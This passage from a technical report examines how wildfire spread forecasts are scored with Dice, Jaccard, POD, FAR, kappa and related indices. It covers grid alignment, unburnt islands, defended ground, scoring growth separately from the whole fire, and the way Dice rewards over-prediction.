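The function returns only the score, so anyone who also wants POD and FAR has to measure the areas separately.

FireBench's documentation strongly recommends valid polygons, but the function doesn't check whether polygons are valid. An outline that crosses itself, like a figure of eight, is invalid, and software may miscalculate its area. If pieces are duplicated or overlap, the software may also count the same ground twice. The last step could then hide the problem by turning an impossible Dice of 1.1 into a perfect 1. It is worth repairing the outlines before scoring and plotting any forecast that gets a perfect score.

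The grid functions count cells and require two grids with the same number of rows and columns, but they can't check whether the grids cover the same ground. If one grid is a cell too far east, the functions will still return a score, but they will count a strip of misses on one side of the fire and a strip of false alarms on the other.

Cell size matters most when the cells are large compared with the fire. A 1,000-hectare fire fills about 1,235 cells on a 90 m grid but only ten on a 1 km grid, where each wrong cell represents a tenth of the fire's area. The analyst also needs a rule for partly burnt cells. Marking every cell the fire touched makes the mapped fire larger than marking only cells that were at least half burnt, so both maps need the same rule.

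Smaller cells help only up to a point. Milne and colleagues ran Australis with average cell spacings from 50 m to 750 m. Agreement with the reconstructed fire improved as the spacing shrank from 750 m to 250 m, then levelled off. They concluded that the error remaining below 250 m came from other sources, such as the vegetation map and wind measurements from a weather station 75 km away.

### Unburnt islands

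Fires often leave unburnt islands inside the perimeter. Suppose a fire's outer edge encloses 1,000 hectares, of which 100 did not burn, and a forecast predicts the outer edge perfectly but includes no islands. The forecast scores perfectly if the analyst fills in the islands on the observed map, but if the analyst keeps them, those 100 hectares count as false alarms, giving a FAR of 0.10 and a Dice of 0.95.

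A forecast can also contain unburnt islands that the observed perimeter does not show. On the Bobcat and Mineral fires, the support vector machine that Shaddy and colleagues tested left such islands inside its predicted fires, while their neural network left none. If the observed perimeter is filled in, each island counts as a miss, even if the ground there did not burn.

Whether to fill in unburnt islands inside the perimeter depends on the purpose. Filling them in on both maps makes sense for planning a containment line, where the outer edge matters. For an estimate of smoke or lost vegetation, the islands should stay, provided that the observation can show them. An infrared image may not be enough, because a cool patch inside a fire could be unburnt or could have burnt out hours earlier. The analyst should treat both maps the same way and report the choice.

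### Ground that crews defended

Most simulators account for firefighting little or not at all. If crews hold a fire at a road and the simulated fire crosses it, the simulated burned area beyond the road counts as a false alarm. The simulation may have correctly predicted where the fire would have spread without the crews, but overlaying the two maps can't confirm that.

A simulated fire that nothing stops will eventually burn all the available fuel, and its final score then depends more on the fuel map than on the fire model. Filippi and colleagues simulated two Mediterranean fires where this was a problem. The Suartone fire burnt about 456 hectares of Corsica in July 2003, while crews worked on both flanks. A simulation that ran until the fire went out by itself burnt a much larger area. For the Lançon-Provence fire of 2005, which burnt about 800 hectares, they ran four versions of a model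 without any firefighting. Three of the versions spread at very different speeds but kept going until they ran out of fuel, so they ended with the same burnt area, and Dice, Jaccard and kappa could not distinguish them.

One remedy is to score only the hours before crews had much effect. Another is to exclude the ground behind lines that crews are known to have held, and to publish the score both with and without that ground. Adding those lines to the simulation also removes the false alarms, but it uses information from after the forecast was made, so the result is no longer a forecast score.

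A machine-learning model trained on real fires learns from perimeters that firefighting crews helped to shape, so it may predict smaller fires than a simulator of free-burning fire. A lower FAR would therefore not prove that it models fire spread better.

### Ground that had already burnt

A forecast for an existing fire usually starts from its current perimeter. Everything inside that perimeter has already burnt, so it will count as a hit unless the analyst removes it.

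Suppose a fire grows from 1,000 to 1,200 hectares. One forecast predicts no growth. Another predicts 300 hectares of growth, of which 150 burn, so it misses 50 hectares and has 150 hectares of false alarms.

| Forecast | Area scored | Dice | POD | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | Whole fire | 0.909 | 0.833 | 0 |
| 300 ha of growth, half right | Whole fire | 0.920 | 0.958 | 0.115 |
| No growth | Growth only | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
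| 300 ha of growth, half right | Growth only | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

When the whole fire is scored, the forecast that predicted three-quarters of the new burning has a Dice coefficient only 0.011 higher than the no-growth forecast, which has the better FAR. The difference between the two forecasts is obvious when only the growth is scored.

The no-growth score depends only on how much the fire grew. If it grew by a fraction g of its starting area, Dice is 2/(2 + g):

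| Growth during the forecast | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice for a no-growth forecast | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

A Dice score of 0.90 for the whole fire is poor if the fire grew by 10% but good if it doubled.

Whole-fire scoring can also put a useful forecast below a useless one. Let A be the area already burnt, G the observed growth, P the predicted growth and h the part of P that burns. The two Dice scores are:

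Forecast: 2(A + h)/(2A + G + P)

No growth: 2A/(2A + G)

The forecast has a higher whole-fire Dice than a forecast of no growth only if h/P is greater than A/(2A + G), which is half the no-growth Dice. In the example, more than 45% of the predicted growth has to burn. If only 120 of the 300 hectares predicted had burnt, the forecast would still have covered 60% of the actual growth, but its whole-fire Dice would be 0.896, below the 0.909 for predicting no growth.

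Current models often fall short of that mark. The best model in the Canadian next-day test had a FAR of about 0.64 on the easiest test set, so about 36% of its predicted growth burnt. At that rate, a forecast would have a lower whole-fire Dice score than a "no growth" forecast for any fire that grew by less than about 78% in a day. Yet the model clearly had some skill at predicting where fires would spread.

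Growth should therefore have its own scores, and any whole-fire score should appear beside the no-growth score for the same fire. Several recent studies score growth separately. Ettahri and colleagues count only newly burnt cells, and their no-growth forecast, which machine-learning papers call "persistence", had a POD of zero on all three test sets. In their 2026 work on imitating WRF-SFIRE, Shaddy and colleagues scored the cells that burnt within a three-hour interval and plotted Dice against the area of growth. *Short-term forecasting of wildfire spread* (2026) also calls for evaluation focused on newly burning cells. Its two lowest scores were for times when only three or four cells were burning, all of them new ignitions.

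Other studies score the accumulated fire. *Random Forest-Informed Cellular Automaton for Large-Scale Wildfire Spread Modelling* compares the total predicted and observed burnt areas up to each day. This is reasonable for a simulation that starts at ignition, because the earlier growth was also predicted, but one badly predicted day late in a long fire will hardly change the score.

The FireBench tests on the Caldor fire are more prone to the problem. A model may start from the first perimeter of each test period. Costes and colleagues don't score that perimeter, but the Dice and Jaccard functions compare whole fires, so the ground inside it counts as hits at every later time. The benchmark's "burn area bias" avoids this because it is the difference between the simulated and observed areas in acres, so the shared starting area cancels out. The fire grew by 19,992 acres from 26 to 28 August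 2021, and a model whose total area is off by 5,000 acres at the end of that period gets half the maximum score.

Active-fire data sets have a related problem, since a cell that burns today may still be burning tomorrow. Paulvannan Kanmani and colleagues compare the persistence forecast, which predicts no spread, with the best published model on two widely used American data sets. They measure average precision, the area under the precision–recall curve. Persistence scored 0.115 against 0.284 on one data set, or 40% of the best score, and 0.193 against 0.372 on the other, or 52%.

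In *FireSenseNet*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2026) scored three models on next-day fire alone, then again after adding the previous day's fire to the target and relabelling cells of unknown status as unburnt. The best model's Dice (F1) rose from 0.418 to 0.603 and the weakest model's from 0.350 to 0.525, so the best model's lead over the weakest shrank from 19% to 15%. Han and colleagues attribute the rise to both changes, but relabelling can't raise the Dice of a fixed prediction, because it can only add false alarms, which lower Dice, or correct negatives, which Dice ignores. The previous day's fire is the more likely cause. Even the scores on next-day fire alone may include some credit for persistence, because the data set's next-day map can contain cells that were already burning.

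Including old fire can also spoil a model's training. Paulvannan Kanmani and colleagues trained one type of neural network in two ways and tested both versions on new growth in five California fires. The version trained to reproduce the whole burnt area had an average precision of 0.023, below the 0.037 from ranking cells by their distance from the front. The version trained only on unburnt cells near the front scored 0.077. The two versions also used different loss functions, the formulas that penalise errors in training, so the target may not explain the whole gap. But about 59% of the first version's target was fire, mostly ground that had already burnt, so its training put little weight on predicting where the front would go next.

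When only growth is scored, a "no growth" forecast scores zero and is too easy to beat. The distance ranking is a better baseline, as is the Canadian test's forecast, which expands the fire by one cell in every direction. *Short-term forecasting of wildfire spread* uses another simple rule, which ranks each cell by how many of its eight neighbours are burning.

To score growth, the analyst removes the same starting perimeter from both maps. The starting and final observations should come from the same source. If an aircraft maps the round 1,000-hectare fire correctly and the next perimeter is half a VIIRS pixel too far out on every side, the fire will seem to have grown by 221 hectares when it has not grown at all. Analysts should still score growth rather than the whole fire, but they need to be careful with the observations because growth scores are also more sensitive to timing. The perfect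 forecast whose whole-fire Dice fell by 0.04 when the aircraft was an hour late would lose 0.20 on growth alone.

Dice is 0/0 when neither map shows any growth, so these periods need their own rule. FireBench's grid function scores them as 1, which rewards a correct forecast of no spread but can raise the average score when many periods have no growth. Paulvannan Kanmani and colleagues found no growth in 48 of the 370 snapshots in their California test set, so such periods are common enough to report separately.

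Readers can sometimes recover the growth scores from a paper that gives only whole-fire scores. If both maps contain the whole starting area, the correctly predicted growth is POD × observed final area − starting area, and the total predicted growth is POD × observed final area/(1 − FAR) − starting area. For the forecast in the table, these formulas give 150 and 300 hectares. Rounding in the published scores can make the results unreliable when the fire grew only a little.

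### The extent of the map

Measures that count correct negatives change with the extent of the map, unlike Dice, POD and FAR. The simplest is accuracy, the share of the map that the forecast got right. If a fire burns 1,000 hectares of a 100,000-hectare map, a forecast of no fire is 99% accurate. Maps in machine-learning data sets are also mostly unburnt. In the Mediterranean data that Anastasiou and colleagues used, each map has 4,096 cells, of which about 100 burnt on average, so a forecast of no fire would be about 98% accurate.

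Cohen's kappa corrects accuracy for chance:

**Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Observed agreement is the accuracy. Chance agreement is the average accuracy we would get if each map kept its total burnt area but its burnt cells were scattered at random. It equals the product of the predicted and observed burnt shares of the map plus the product of the two unburnt shares.

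The forecast from the start of the report has 800 hectares of hits, 200 of misses and 400 of false alarms. On a 10,000-hectare map, its accuracy is 0.94. The predicted fire covers 12% of the map and the observed fire 10%, so chance agreement is 0.12 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.90 = 0.804. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.804)/(1 − 0.804) = 0.69. A blank forecast gets a kappa of 0 on a map of any size, because its accuracy equals chance agreement.

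Kappa still depends on where the map ends:

| Map | Accuracy | Kappa | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 ha (only the two outlines) | 57% | −0.24 | 0.727 |
| 10,000 ha | 94% | 0.69 | 0.727 |
| 100,000 ha | 99.4% | 0.72 | 0.727 |

Kappa approaches Dice as the map grows, so it adds almost nothing to Dice on a very large map. On a small map, kappa partly measures how tightly someone cropped it.

Filippi and colleagues showed this with an artificial fire that spread equally in all directions and a simulation of it that spread slightly too fast. When they scored the same pair of fires on a large map and a small one, only kappa changed. They advise caution in using kappa to compare simulations that may not cover the same area. Milne and colleagues scored the four phases of the Boorabbin fire with a version of kappa that also compares arrival times, and got values from 0.33 to 0.62. Differences between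 phases could partly reflect how much unburnt land each comparison included.

*Does Your Wildfire Prediction Model Actually Work, or Just Score Well?* (2026) crops the map to the fire, scoring spread only on cells inside the predicted or observed burnt area. This removes the arbitrary border and leaves Dice unchanged. Accuracy within that area equals the Jaccard index, which is why the first row of the table shows 57%.

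Cropping is riskier for scores that rank cells by their probability of burning, because the choice of cells then depends partly on where the fire burnt. Paulvannan Kanmani and colleagues report making a similar mistake in their first test. They chose cells by working outwards through ground that later burnt, so the test included distant cells mainly where the fire had gone. In one snapshot of the Creek fire, 61% of the cells chosen this way burnt, compared with 31% when they used every unburnt cell within about 4.5 km of the current front.

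Under the first method, ranking cells only by distance from the front, nearest first, reached about 88% of the best model's average precision. Ranking the farthest cells first also looked informative, even though fire usually reaches the nearest cells first, but it did worse than chance under the corrected method. Any measure that depends on which cells are included needs a boundary that the analyst could have drawn before the fire spread.

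## How the scores treat over-prediction and under-prediction

Swapping the misses and false alarms in the earlier example left Dice unchanged, but it also changed the observed fire from 1,000 hectares to 1,200, so the two forecasts were not for the same fire. When two forecasts are for the same fire, the observed area is fixed, so each extra hectare of misses means one less hectare of hits, while extra false alarms leave the hits unchanged. Whether Dice treats over-prediction and under-prediction of the same fire equally therefore depends on what we mean by errors of equal size.

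### Three meanings of an equal error

In each comparison below, the smaller of the two areas, predicted or observed, lies entirely inside the larger.

| Errors equal in | Over-prediction | Dice | Under-prediction | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | 200 ha for a 100 ha fire | 0.667 | 50 ha for a 100 ha fire | 0.667 |
| Area | 120 ha for a 100 ha fire | 0.909 | 80 ha for a 100 ha fire | 0.889 |
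| Distance | Radius of 1,200 m for a 1,000 m fire | 0.820 | Radius of 800 m for a 1,000 m fire | 0.780 |

Dice treats over-prediction and under-prediction equally only when the forecast area is wrong by the same factor. If the smaller area lies entirely inside the larger, a forecast k times too large and one k times too small both score 2/(1 + k). *Conditional Performance Evaluation* (Duff, Cawson and colleagues, 2018) reports two simulations that come close to this, both of fires that burnt in Victoria, Australia, on 7 February 2009. The simulated Bunyip fire was 3.9 times too large and covered almost all of the real one. The simulated Churchill fire was 3.8 times too small and lay almost entirely inside the real one. Dice works out at 0.41 for both, although the Bunyip simulation had about 22,600 hectares of false alarms and the Churchill simulation about 4,300 hectares of misses.

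For errors of equal area, over-prediction gets a higher Dice coefficient than under-prediction, and the gap widens as the error grows. For the 100-hectare fire, a forecast that is 50 hectares too large scores 0.80, while one that is 50 hectares too small scores 0.667. With an error of 100 hectares, over-prediction scores 0.667 and under-prediction scores zero, because the under-predicting forecast has no area left.

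Over-prediction also gets a better Dice score when the errors are equal in distance, even though it misclassifies more ground. The perimeter drawn 200 m too wide has 138 hectares of false alarms, while the one drawn 200 m too narrow has 113 hectares of misses. This can affect how simulators are tuned. If a fire spreads equally in all directions, its radius is proportional to its speed, so a model that runs 20% too fast will get a better Dice score than one that runs 20% too slow. Stephens and colleagues report a similar preference for over-prediction in flood mapping.

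### Where to draw the perimeter of an uncertain fire

The preference is stronger when a forecaster doesn't know where the fire will stop. Suppose an ensemble (a set of simulations of one fire with varied inputs) gives every grid cell a probability of burning, and the forecaster has to turn these probabilities into one perimeter. Let P be the predicted area and O the observed area, both counted in cells, so that Dice is 2H/(P + O). Adding a cell with burn probability p increases P by 1 and increases the hits by p on average:

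New Dice ≈ 2(H + p)/(P + O + 1)

The top of the fraction has grown by 2p and the bottom by 1. The fraction therefore rises if 2p is greater than its old value:

**Add the cell if p > Dice/2**

The Jaccard index has the same threshold. Adding the cell increases the hits by p but increases the area inside at least one outline by only 1 − p, because a cell that burns is already inside the observed outline. Jaccard rises if p/(1 − p) is greater than its current value, which is the same condition as p > Dice/2.

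To find the perimeter with the best Dice score, the forecaster can start with the cells most likely to burn and keep adding the next most likely cell until its probability of burning falls below half the current Dice. If the best achievable Dice is 0.6, this perimeter includes every cell with more than a 30% chance of burning, and some of those cells are more than twice as likely to survive as to burn.

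For example, suppose a forecast gives 100 hectares a 90% chance of burning, 200 hectares a 60% chance, 300 hectares a 40% chance and 600 hectares a 20% chance. The expected burned area is 450 hectares.

| Perimeter includes | Predicted area | Average hits | POD | FAR | Dice | Area bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% only | 100 ha | 90 ha | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 60% and above | 300 ha | 210 ha | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
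| 40% and above | 600 ha | 330 ha | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 1.33 |
| 20% and above | 1,200 ha | 450 ha | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 2.67 |

A forecaster who included only ground that was more likely than not to burn would draw the 300-hectare perimeter. The 600-hectare perimeter scores higher on Dice, and it is a third larger than the average fire. The Dice threshold for including ground is half of 0.63, or about 31%, so the perimeter includes the ground with a 40% chance of burning but not the ground with a 20% chance.

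All four perimeters come from the same probability map, so the forecaster's knowledge of the fire is the same in every row. Mason (1999), in *Integrated verification procedures for forecasts and warnings*, calls measures such as POD and FAR potentially misleading, partly because they change with the threshold for a "yes" forecast.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) support the derivation in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, where they prove that the threshold that maximizes F1 (Dice) is half the maximum F1. Their proof assumes calibrated probabilities, so that cells given a 30% chance of burning burn 30% of the time. Since F1 can't exceed 1, this threshold can't exceed 50%.

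They also prove that a model with no information gets its best expected F1 by predicting "yes" everywhere, though the gain can be tiny. On an average map in the Mediterranean data, predicting that every cell will burn gives a Dice of 0.048, while predicting that a random half of the cells will burn gives 0.047.

*Optimizing F-measure* (2012) shows that a model whose outputs are not true probabilities can still reach the best Dice if it ranks the cells in the right order. The best threshold will then differ from half the best Dice, so an analyst should choose it using a separate set of fires.

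Meteorologists found the same preference earlier. In 1989, Ian Mason showed that the critical success index (Jaccard) peaks when forecasters predict an event more often than it happens, according to Baldwin and Kain's *Examining the Sensitivity of Various Performance Measures* (2004). They tested the effect on areas by placing a circular forecast some distance from a circular observation and varying the forecast's size. Whenever the forecast was off-centre, the index peaked at an area bias above 1, meaning the forecast was larger than the observation, and the bias that gave the highest score increased with the displacement.

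The same geometry applies to fire. If a forecast places a round fire of radius 1,000 m 500 m from its true position, the circle with the highest Dice score has about 1.27 times the fire's area. If the error is 1,000 m, the best circle has about 2.25 times the fire's area, and enlarging the forecast from the fire's true size to that size raises Dice from 0.39 to 0.46 without locating the fire any more accurately.

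The eastern region of the US National Weather Service told its offices to be 80% confident before issuing a winter storm warning, apparently to reduce false alarms. Gerapetritis and Pelissier (2004), in *On the Behavior of the Critical Success Index*, object that a forecaster with reliable probabilities would have to withhold warnings for storms that were more likely than not. Under the half-Dice rule, no threshold above 50% can maximise the critical success index for such a forecaster.

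They also work out which ratio is more worth improving. When POD is greater than 1 − FAR, lowering FAR by one point raises the index more than raising POD by one point. This was true of about 85% of the 77 seasonal scores they examined. It is also true of the forecast from the start of the report, which has a POD of 0.80 and a FAR of 0.333. Raising its POD by 0.05 would increase Dice from 0.727 to 0.747, while lowering its FAR by 0.05 would increase Dice to 0.756. But simply shrinking a perimeter to lower FAR usually lowers POD as well.

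### When the half-Dice rule fails

The derivation divides one average by another. This works well when the score covers many fires added together, or when errors in different places largely cancel. It can fail for a single fire, where a whole flank may burn or stay unburned together.

Suppose 100 hectares are certain to burn and a wind change has a 40% chance of burning another 300 on one flank. If the forecaster leaves out the flank, Dice is 1 when the wind holds and 0.4 when it changes, an average of 0.76. If the forecaster includes it, Dice is 0.4 when the wind holds and 1 when it changes, an average of 0.64. Leaving out the flank therefore scores better on average. Under the rule, however, the flank would be included, because its 40% chance of burning is above about 31%, half of the 0.625 Dice that the averaged formula gives for the smaller perimeter. In this all-or-nothing case, including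 the flank gives the higher average only if its chance of burning is above 50%.

If we add up the areas from many such fires and calculate one score from the totals, including the flank every time scores higher (0.71) than leaving it out every time (0.625). The averaging method can therefore change which perimeter a forecaster should draw.

Where the rule holds, the best-scoring perimeter is at least as large as the 50% contour, but not necessarily larger than the fire. Suppose 100 hectares have a 90% chance of burning and another 2,000 have a 10% chance. On average 290 hectares burn, but the best perimeter encloses only the first 100, for a Dice of 0.46. The other 2,000 hectares fall below the 23% threshold, even though they account for 200 of the 290 hectares expected to burn.

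### Models trained or selected on Dice

Developers can build this preference into a model without choosing a threshold. A neural network outputs a value between 0 and 1 for each cell, and a Dice loss is 1 minus the Dice calculated from those values. By the same algebra as before, the network minimises this loss by pushing a cell's value towards 1 if its chance of burning is above half the Dice, and towards 0 otherwise. A cell with an output of 0.95 might therefore have only a 40% chance of burning. Comparing the outputs with how often such cells burn would show whether they can be read as probabilities.

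Anastasiou and colleagues trained their Mediterranean models on a mixture of Dice loss and binary cross-entropy, which rewards accurate probabilities. They also used Dice to tune settings and choose between models. Their best model still under-predicted the total burnt area, so optimising Dice doesn't guarantee over-prediction.

The 2,000-hectare example suggests a reason. Most of their fires were small, so ground far from an ignition point rarely burnt. A model that couldn't predict which fires would become large would score best by leaving that ground out of its forecasts. It would then overpredict the size of small fires and underpredict that of large ones, as their best model did.

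When forecasts are selected by Dice, the perimeter also depends on how predictable the rest of the fire is. A hillside with a 25% chance of burning belongs inside the perimeter if the fire is hard to predict and the best achievable Dice is 0.4, but outside it if the fire is easy to predict and the best is 0.8, even though the people living there face the same risk. Lipton and colleagues describe the same dependence in software that labels documents, where whether an item gets a label depends on the probabilities of the other items in the batch.

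### A tie at Suartone

Filippi and colleagues compared two runs of the same model for the Suartone fire. They let one run until the fire went out by itself, which produced too large a burned area, and stopped the other when its area equalled the observed area. The Sørensen (Dice) and Jaccard scores of the two runs were "very similar, if not equal". They explain that over-estimation in the longer run had the same effect on the scores as under-estimation in the shorter one.

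The shorter run's stopping rule fixed its area bias at 1, so its forecast fire was the right size but partly in the wrong place, with as many hectares of false alarms as of misses. It tied with a run whose fire was much too big.

Suppose both runs had a Dice score of 0.70 on this 456-hectare fire. The shorter run would have had 137 hectares of misses and 137 of false alarms. A longer run that covered the whole fire could have had 391 hectares of false alarms. Their Dice scores would be the same, but POD would be 0.70 for the shorter run and 1 for the longer one, and FAR would be 0.30 and 0.46, respectively.

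Other scores did differ between the real runs, but they were not all better for the same run. Kappa was worse for the longer run because that run's extra area was large compared with the map. Of two scores that use the timing of the spread, one was better for the shorter run and the other for the longer run.

### Which error is worse?

Carrillo, Cortés and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing Data Uncertainty in Forest Fire Spread Prediction*, argue that a score should penalise misses more than false alarms. They reason that simulators leave out firefighting, so a good simulation should predict a larger area than actually burnt, and one that predicts a smaller area is probably wrong.

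The argument is convincing for ground that crews defended. Duff, Cawson and colleagues report that firefighting in grassland limited the spread of the flanks in the Stawell fire in Victoria. The simulation covered 21,624 hectares, while the fire burnt 7,511, and some of the excess may be ground that crews saved. But they mention no such effect in their description of the Bunyip fire, where the simulation was nearly four times too large. Reducing the penalty for every false alarm would improve the scores of both simulations. Excluding defended ground from the score, as described earlier, is more precise.

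A separate argument for penalising misses is that they do more harm than false alarms, since people in the path of an unpredicted fire may get no warning. The meteorologist Allan Murphy observed in 1991 that forecasters of rare, severe events generally over-forecast because people see a missed event as more serious than a false alarm. Ebert and Milne quote the remark in their 2022 study of avalanche forecasting, *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*.

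False alarms can also do harm. A perimeter that is too large can lead officials to evacuate people who would have been safe, or to send crews to an inactive flank when they are needed at another fire. Residents who have left home for nothing may be slower to leave next time. Gerapetritis and Pelissier doubt that false alarms and hits affect the public in the proportions that the critical success index assumes, and caution that raising the index score may not make warnings more effective.

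The best balance between over-prediction and under-prediction depends on the decision the forecast informs. Baldwin and Kain describe a city that had to decide when to treat slippery roads. A provider that forecast the hazard 1.8 times as often as it occurred was worth more to the city than an unbiased provider, although the unbiased one had the better percentage correct. But Baldwin and Kain found that when a user's precautions are expensive compared with the loss they prevent, the most valuable forecast was smaller than the observed event.

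### Eight error functions on one Greek fire

Carrillo and colleagues tested eight ways of weighing the two errors. In the table, O is the observed area and P is the predicted area. The last two columns apply each formula to a 100-hectare fire, and lower values are better. Their "BIAS" differs from the area bias used elsewhere in this report. In the AIA+CB row, γ, the weight on hits, is set to 1.

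| Name | Error function | 20 ha too much | 20 ha too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIAS | (M + F)/O | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| BIAS+FAR | ½[(M + F)/O + F/P] | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| BIAS−FAR | ½[(M + F)/O − F/P] | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| FAR+POD | ½[M/O + F/P] | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| BIAS+IR | ½[(M + F)/O + (M + F)/P] | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| AIA | F + 2M | 20 | 40 |
| AIA+CB | F + 2M − γH | −80 | −40 |
| PFA-MR | (H/P)F + (H/P + H/O)M | 17 | 36 |

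Six of the eight favour the larger forecast here, as the team wanted. BIAS treats the two errors equally, and BIAS+FAR penalises over-prediction more.

Some of the formulas also give very poor forecasts good scores. On the team's test map, where 55 cells burnt, a forecast that missed all 55 and falsely predicted 10 others would get a BIAS−FAR error of 0.09. A forecast that found 44 of the 55 with no false alarms would get a worse error of 0.10. PFA-MR gives the forecast with no hits an error of zero, because both of its weights are multiples of the number of hits. Carrillo and colleagues noticed that both functions could score worse forecasts better, and they rejected PFA-MR as unreliable.

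They then used each function to tune the simulator FARSITE on a fire that burnt 1,761 hectares in Arkadia, Greece, in August 2011. A genetic algorithm searched for the inputs that best reproduced the spread between 09:43 and 11:27 on the first morning, by repeatedly combining and altering the best inputs found so far. They ran the simulator with the resulting inputs to predict the perimeter at 08:49 the next day.

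AIA gives misses double weight, yet it led to the forecast with the fewest hits. BIAS led to the forecast with the most hits, though that forecast over-predicted the fire in some places. The forecasts from FAR+POD and AIA+CB fitted the fire well in the morning but greatly over-predicted it the next day. The team preferred BIAS, BIAS+FAR and BIAS+IR, but could not say which was best.

The result gives little support to the idea that penalising misses during tuning will prevent them later. Two of the three preferred functions don't penalise misses more in the 20-hectare comparison. One fire isn't enough to decide the question, especially when the tuning period was less than two hours and the forecast covered more than 21.

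### Weighting the errors openly

The usual way to change the balance within Dice is the F-beta score:

**F-beta = (1 + β²)H / [(1 + β²)H + β²M + F]**

The Fβ score equals the Dice coefficient when β is 1. Raising β above 1 gives misses more weight than false alarms, and lowering it below 1 does the reverse. Because the formula squares β, a value of 2 gives misses four times the weight of false alarms.

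The forecast from the start of the report has an F-beta score of 0.769 with β = 2 and 0.690 with β = 0.5. Swapping the numbers of misses and false alarms swaps these two scores. F-beta can therefore distinguish two forecasts that have the same Dice score, but someone must first decide which error matters more. An analyst should choose β before seeing the results and publish Dice as well.

The choice of β also changes which perimeter scores best. The derivation used for Dice gives a probability threshold of F-beta/(1 + β²). For the 1,200-hectare probability map above, the best perimeter covers 300 hectares with β = 0.5, 600 with β = 1 and all 1,200 with β = 2.

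The Peirce skill score, which comes from weather forecasting, is POD minus the false alarm rate. Ebert and Milne argue that it is the only adequate skill score for rare and severe events, but on a fire map it would encourage far more over-prediction than Dice, by an amount that depends on how much area the map covers. The score rises whenever the forecaster adds a cell whose chance of burning is above the share of the map that burns. If a fire burns 1,000 hectares, that threshold is 10% on a 10,000-hectare map and 1% on a 100,000-hectare map.

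It is clearer to state the costs directly. If each missed hectare costs m and each hectare of false alarms costs f, the total is:

**Cost = m × M + f × F**

Including a cell lowers the expected loss if its burn probability is above f/(f + m), where f is the loss from a false alarm and m is the loss from a miss. This threshold is 50% when the two errors are equally harmful, 33% when a miss is twice as harmful as a false alarm and 10% when it is nine times as harmful. Keith and Mason (2002), in *The value in probabilities for aerodrome forecasts*, likewise found that the threshold that minimizes costs for an airport forecast depends only on the costs of misses and false alarms. A threshold set this way does not change with the difficulty of the forecast, unlike the Dice threshold.

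Comparing the two thresholds shows that, at the best-scoring perimeter, Dice penalizes a missed hectare (2 − Dice)/Dice times as much as a false-alarm hectare. This ratio equals 1 divided by the Jaccard index.

| Best achievable Dice | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for including a cell | 15% | 25% | 30% | 40% | 45% |
| Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms | 5.7 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

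An agency might well accept a ratio of 2.3, but it would be odd to want a higher ratio for fires that are harder to predict.

Baldwin and Kain use a slightly different version, in which a precaution costs C wherever the forecaster predicts the event, and an unprotected place loses L if the event happens. The total expense is C × (H + F) + L × M, and a probability threshold of C/L minimizes it. For the probability map above, the perimeter with the lowest expense covers 1,200 hectares when C/L is 0.1, 600 when it is 0.3 and 300 when it is 0.5.

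They also examine a threat score that includes the cost ratio, H/[H + (C/L)F + M], but this weighted score is less reliable than the expense itself. When C/L was 0.5 in their displaced-circle test, the weighted score still favoured over-prediction, while the estimate of value favoured under-prediction. Similarly, on the probability map at the same ratio, the weighted score is highest for the 600-hectare perimeter, while the expense is lowest for the 300-hectare one.

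The penalty for an error can also vary from cell to cell, so that missing a hectare of houses counts for more than missing a hectare of scrub. The analyst then adds up the penalties over the map. Getting people to agree on the penalties is difficult, and different users of the same forecast will have different ones. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) therefore recommends checking performance at the probabilities at which users would act. This is easier if the forecaster publishes the probability map and analysts score it directly.

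### The Area Difference Index

For someone trying to improve a simulator, it may be more useful to report the two errors separately than to weight them. Duff, Chong and Tolhurst (2016), in *Indices for the evaluation of wildfire spread simulations*, compared several measures on idealised fires and an Australian wildfire, including the Area Difference Index (ADI) and the Shape Deviation Index. Both have separate parts for over-prediction and under-prediction. Ott, Adhikari and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Fire Propagation across Heterogeneous Landscapes Using WyoFire*, adopted the ADI from that work and give its formulas:

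**ADI = (F + M)/H**

**Over-prediction part = F/H**

**Under-prediction part = M/H**

The forecast from the start of the report has an ADI of 0.75, of which 0.50 is over-prediction and 0.25 is under-prediction. A perfect forecast has an ADI of zero. The index has no upper limit, and it is undefined if the forecast and observed areas don't overlap.

The total ADI adds no information to Dice, because it equals 2/Dice − 2 and so always ranks forecasts of one fire in the same order as Dice. It also favours over-prediction, as Dice does. On a 100-hectare fire, predicting 20 hectares too much gives an ADI of 0.20, while predicting 20 hectares too little gives 0.25, because the misses reduce the hits in the denominator. ADI's advantage is that its parts add up to the total, unlike POD and FAR.

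Duff, Cawson and colleagues used the index to compare two test models on nine Australian fires. These are the results for three of them:

| Fire | Model | Under-prediction | Over-prediction | ADI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunyip | First | 0.00 | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| | Second | 0.01 | 2.21 | 2.22 |
| Churchill | First | 2.84 | 0.01 | 2.85 |
| | Second | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Redesdale | First | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
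| | Second | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.61 |

At Redesdale the two models had almost the same total error, but one model's errors were balanced between over-prediction and under-prediction, while the other's were mostly under-prediction. At Churchill the second model removed most of the under-prediction and added a little over-prediction, which was clearly an improvement overall. A developer would still need to explain a large over-prediction at Bunyip.

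Ott and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in ten fires in Wyoming and Montana. Their simulator, WyoFire, tended to over-predict in grassland and shrubland and to under-predict in forest and woodland. Errors in how it handles different fuels could explain this, but the way they drew the perimeter may have contributed. They overlaid the perimeters from many runs with varied weather and fuel moisture, and kept all ground that burnt in at least two runs. If the overlay included all 600 simulations listed for each fire, the final perimeter could include ground that burnt in only about 0.3% of them.

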